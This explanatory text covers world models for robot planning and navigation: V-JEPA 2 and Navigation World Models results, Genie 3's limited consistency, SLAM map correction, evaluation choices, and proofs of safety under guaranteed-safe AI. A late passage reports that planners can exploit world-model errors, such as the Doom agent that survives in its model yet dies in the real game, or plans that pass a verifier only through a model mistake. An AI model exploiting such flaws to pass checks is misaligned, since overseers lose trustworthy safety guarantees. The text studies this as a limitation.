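The V-JEPA 2 paper tests the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and compares it with Octo, which learned to control robots by imitating recorded actions. The table gives the percentage of successes in 20 trials of each task.

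| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65 | 10 |

Planning with a model did better on nearly every task, but the numbers are rough. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. Chance may explain some of this difference because there were so few trials, and the extra photographs may also have helped.

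V-JEPA 2's designers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning with Cosmos took 4 minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. These results don't prove that Cosmos's predictions were less accurate, because V-JEPA 2's planner considered ten times as many movements in each round.

These results also depend on the camera's position. V-JEPA 2 has to infer from the image which way each action will move the arm, and the image may not contain enough information for this if the robot's base is out of view. The designers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked well.

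Newer systems build on the same approach. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the state encoding to preserve information about physical positions and movement. This improved planning on all four benchmark tasks, with success rates of 87% to 100% on three. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's encoder and studies how the transition model improves with more parameters and with data from many kinds of robot.

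### Navigation in unfamiliar places

In *Navigation World Models*, Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict what a robot's camera will show after a given movement. To plan a path, the system generates videos of possible trips and chooses the one whose last frame looks most like a photograph of the goal. For two-second paths in a familiar setting, its average error was 1.13 on a standard measure of distance from the recorded path, compared with 1.93 for NoMaD, a policy trained to imitate recorded trips.

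The model is also more flexible than a fixed policy. When Bar and colleagues required the robot to turn before moving forward, or the reverse, the planner found paths that obeyed the rule and usually ended almost as close to the goal. They could also penalise paths that lead to danger, such as a cliff edge, but this protects the robot only if the model predicts the cliff.

The model predicted much less accurately in unfamiliar places. Bar and colleagues compared the images it predicted four seconds ahead with the real ones, using a measure of visual difference on which lower is better. The model scored 0.295 in a familiar setting and 0.658 in an unfamiliar one. The latter score was not much better than the 0.760 scored in the familiar setting by a version without information about the robot's movements, although the two settings are not strictly comparable.

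Bar and colleagues also trained the model on first-person video of people's daily activities. This improved its score (lower is better) only from 0.658 to 0.652 in the unfamiliar setting, and worsened it from 0.295 to 0.368 in the familiar one. They found that in unfamiliar places, the predicted views gradually come to look like the training data. A robot that relied on a long rollout there would base the later steps of its plan on views that don't match its surroundings.

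Policies that don't use a world model also do worse in unfamiliar environments. In tests reported in *NavWM* (2026), one such policy, NoMaD, reached its goal on 29% of trips in familiar environments and 16% in unfamiliar ones. The success rate of ViNT, an older policy, fell from 24% to 11%.

### Worlds that last a few minutes

Long-term consistency is a separate problem. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system (2025), generates a world from a written description and lets a user or an agent explore it. It creates each frame from the description, the user's actions and the earlier frames, without an explicit three-dimensional map. Google DeepMind says these worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. Reports on a talk the company gave at a 2026 conference for game developers give shorter times. TechSpot reports that a world stays consistent for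 about a minute, and TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* cites a reporter who said smooth play also lasts about a minute.

An invented Greek temple has no real temple to match, so it can't be inaccurate in the way a map of Athens can. It can only be inconsistent, for example if a column is missing when the user comes back. Such inconsistency can make a generated world a bad place to train a robot for the real world. If rooms change whenever the robot has been away for two minutes, learning where it left something won't help it.

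### Robots that correct a map

Many robots avoid this problem by storing an explicit map and updating it. If a robot tracks its position by how its wheels turn, path integration errors also get into its map, because it records what it sees relative to its estimated position. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) is the task of building a map while finding one's place on it.

Suppose a robot drives round the six-junction town, from A through B, C, F, E and D, then back to A. Each street adds an independent error, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, to the robot's running estimate of how far east it is. After six streets, the total error has a standard deviation of 2 × √6, or about 4.9 metres. The robot recognises A from its camera image, but its running estimate puts it 6 metres too far east.

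Since the error is equally likely to have come from any of the six streets, the robot spreads the correction evenly across them. It moves B one metre west on its map, C two metres, F three, E four and D five. Seeing A again improves its estimates of places it can't see from there. For example, the standard deviation of its estimate for D falls from about 4.5 metres to 1.8.

The stated uncertainty also helps the robot avoid a false match. If its total had put it 50 metres from A, a gap of about ten standard deviations, the robot would more likely be at another junction that looked like A. Treating the two junctions as the same place would distort its whole map.

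The robot can give each street a probability too. Suppose its map gives the false street from B to E a 90% chance of existing. Its laser reports a wall 95% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. After one report of a wall, the chance that the street exists falls to about 32%. After a second, it falls to about 2%, if the two readings are independent. The robot can then stop planning routes along that street without treating a single, possibly faulty reading as proof.

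The model in *Navigation World Models* doesn't store a position for each junction, so it has no stored position to correct on a later visit. Bar and colleagues say they are not sure what internal representations allow it to navigate. The model can generate several possible futures, but their spread is a useful measure of uncertainty only if the truth usually falls within it. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version of the approach used in V-JEPA 2 that predicts probabilities. Researchers have so far tested this version only in theory and toy experiments.

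Explicit maps have their own weaknesses. The robot's figure of 4.9 metres depends on its errors being independent. If one wheel is slightly smaller than the other, the robot will drift the same way on every street, and its map may be wrong by far more than the robot estimates. A map of walls and streets also cannot be used to predict how a cup will move when an arm pushes it, whereas a learned model can.

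### Which accuracy to measure

A model can produce convincing images and still be a poor guide to action. In an image 224 pixels square, a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 tall takes up 0.4% of the area. A prediction that left out the pedestrian could still get every other pixel right. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) argues that navigation models are valuable less for their visual realism than for showing what lies ahead in a form a planner can use.

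The right test depends on what the agent does with the model.

| Use | What the model has to get right | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next movement, with frequent re-planning | The effects of small actions from the present state | Success at the real task |
| Planning a long route | How places connect, including places out of sight | Detours and return visits |
| Training a policy inside the model | The results of whatever the trained policy does | The gap between scores in the model and in reality |
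| Checking that a plan is safe | The chance of serious harm, with a known limit on the error | Trials of the situations in which the plan could do harm |

Testing a world model on data unlike what the agent will encounter can miss the errors that matter most. Ha and Schmidhuber's model learned from random play, so a test on more random play might rarely have included the movements that made fireballs disappear, which the trained agent made constantly. Similarly, the networks that gave taxi directions looked excellent until the researchers forced them to take detours.

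Success at the real task also doesn't show why an agent succeeds. An agent that re-plans often can succeed despite a bad transition model, as the robot that moved 9 centimetres instead of 10 did. An engineer who wants to use the same model for longer plans should also test its predictions over longer rollouts, without using new observations to correct them.

### How an agent can notice an error

An agent that compares its predictions with what happens has to allow for chance. If its model is supposed to be right on 99% of steps, one wrong prediction in 100 is no surprise. Five or more would happen only about 0.3% of the time if the errors were independent, so the agent would then have good reason to suspect something was wrong.

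The pattern of errors may also suggest what to correct. If the agent's predictions fail only at B, its map of B is probably wrong. If they start to fail everywhere at once, the agent has more likely lost track of its position, or its sensors are faulty. Chu and colleagues distinguish agents that simulate plans from more advanced ones that revise their own models. On their account, an agent should revise its model when its predictions keep failing in a way that re-planning can't fix.

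Errors are harder to notice before the agent acts on them. A common way to catch them early is to train several models on the same data and check whether they agree. If five models make very different predictions about a corridor, the planner can avoid it or send the robot to explore it carefully. But models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Ha and Schmidhuber say that models with uncertainty estimates help to some extent to keep agents from exploiting model errors, but don't fully solve the problem.

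### Proving that a plan is safe

If an agent could do serious harm, a failed prediction may reveal an error in its world model too late to prevent that harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that such a system should come with a proof of safety. In their framework, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-authors, and colleagues proposed a related system called Scientist AI, which would consider many possible theories of the world and could block an action if the estimated chance of harm was too high.

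A proof of this kind is only as good as its world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a 50-step plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm according to the model. If the model can be wrong by up to ε at each step, then Lobel and Parr's calculation of shared probability gives a limit on the real chance of harm:

p_real ≤ p_model + 1 − (1 − ε)⁵⁰

This assumes that the model records harm as a state the system can't leave. With ε = 0.01, the real chance of harm could reach about 39%. To keep it to about one in a thousand, ε would have to be at most about 0.00002.

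Establishing that level of accuracy by testing alone would be very hard. To be 95% confident that an event's probability is below 0.00002, we would need about 150,000 independent trials in which it never happened. We would need that many for each relevantly different situation, under conditions like those in which the system will work. Knowledge of physics or engineering can reduce the number, for example if we know that a door is too narrow for the robot, but then the proof depends on that knowledge.

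The model doesn't have to be equally accurate about everything, because some errors only make a proof more conservative, while others can make it invalid. Suppose we want to prove that a robot can get from one junction to another. If the map leaves out a real street, the robot may take a longer route, but a proof that it will arrive is still valid. If the map includes a street that doesn't exist, the proof may be invalid. Now suppose we want to prove that the robot can't reach a school playground. An imaginary street only makes this harder to prove, but a street missing from the map could let the robot reach the playground despite the proof.

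Engineers could therefore use a model that deliberately allows for more dangers than really exist, though this may rule out useful plans. In the extreme, if the model allowed anything to happen next, an agent using it would never wrongly judge a plan safe, but only because it would hardly ever judge any plan safe.

Verification also doesn't stop a planner from exploiting errors in the model. A verifier could have correctly proved that the Doom agent would survive for nearly the maximum time inside its model, even though the agent soon died in the real game. A planner that tries thousands of plans until one passes the verifier may find one that passes only because of a mistake in the model. Considering several theories, as Scientist AI would, helps only if at least one of them predicts the danger.

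The system would therefore also need to check its predictions as it carries out a plan, and stop when they are wrong. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its designers would need a backup plan that stays safe when the first model is wrong. Proving that the backup plan is safe would require another model.
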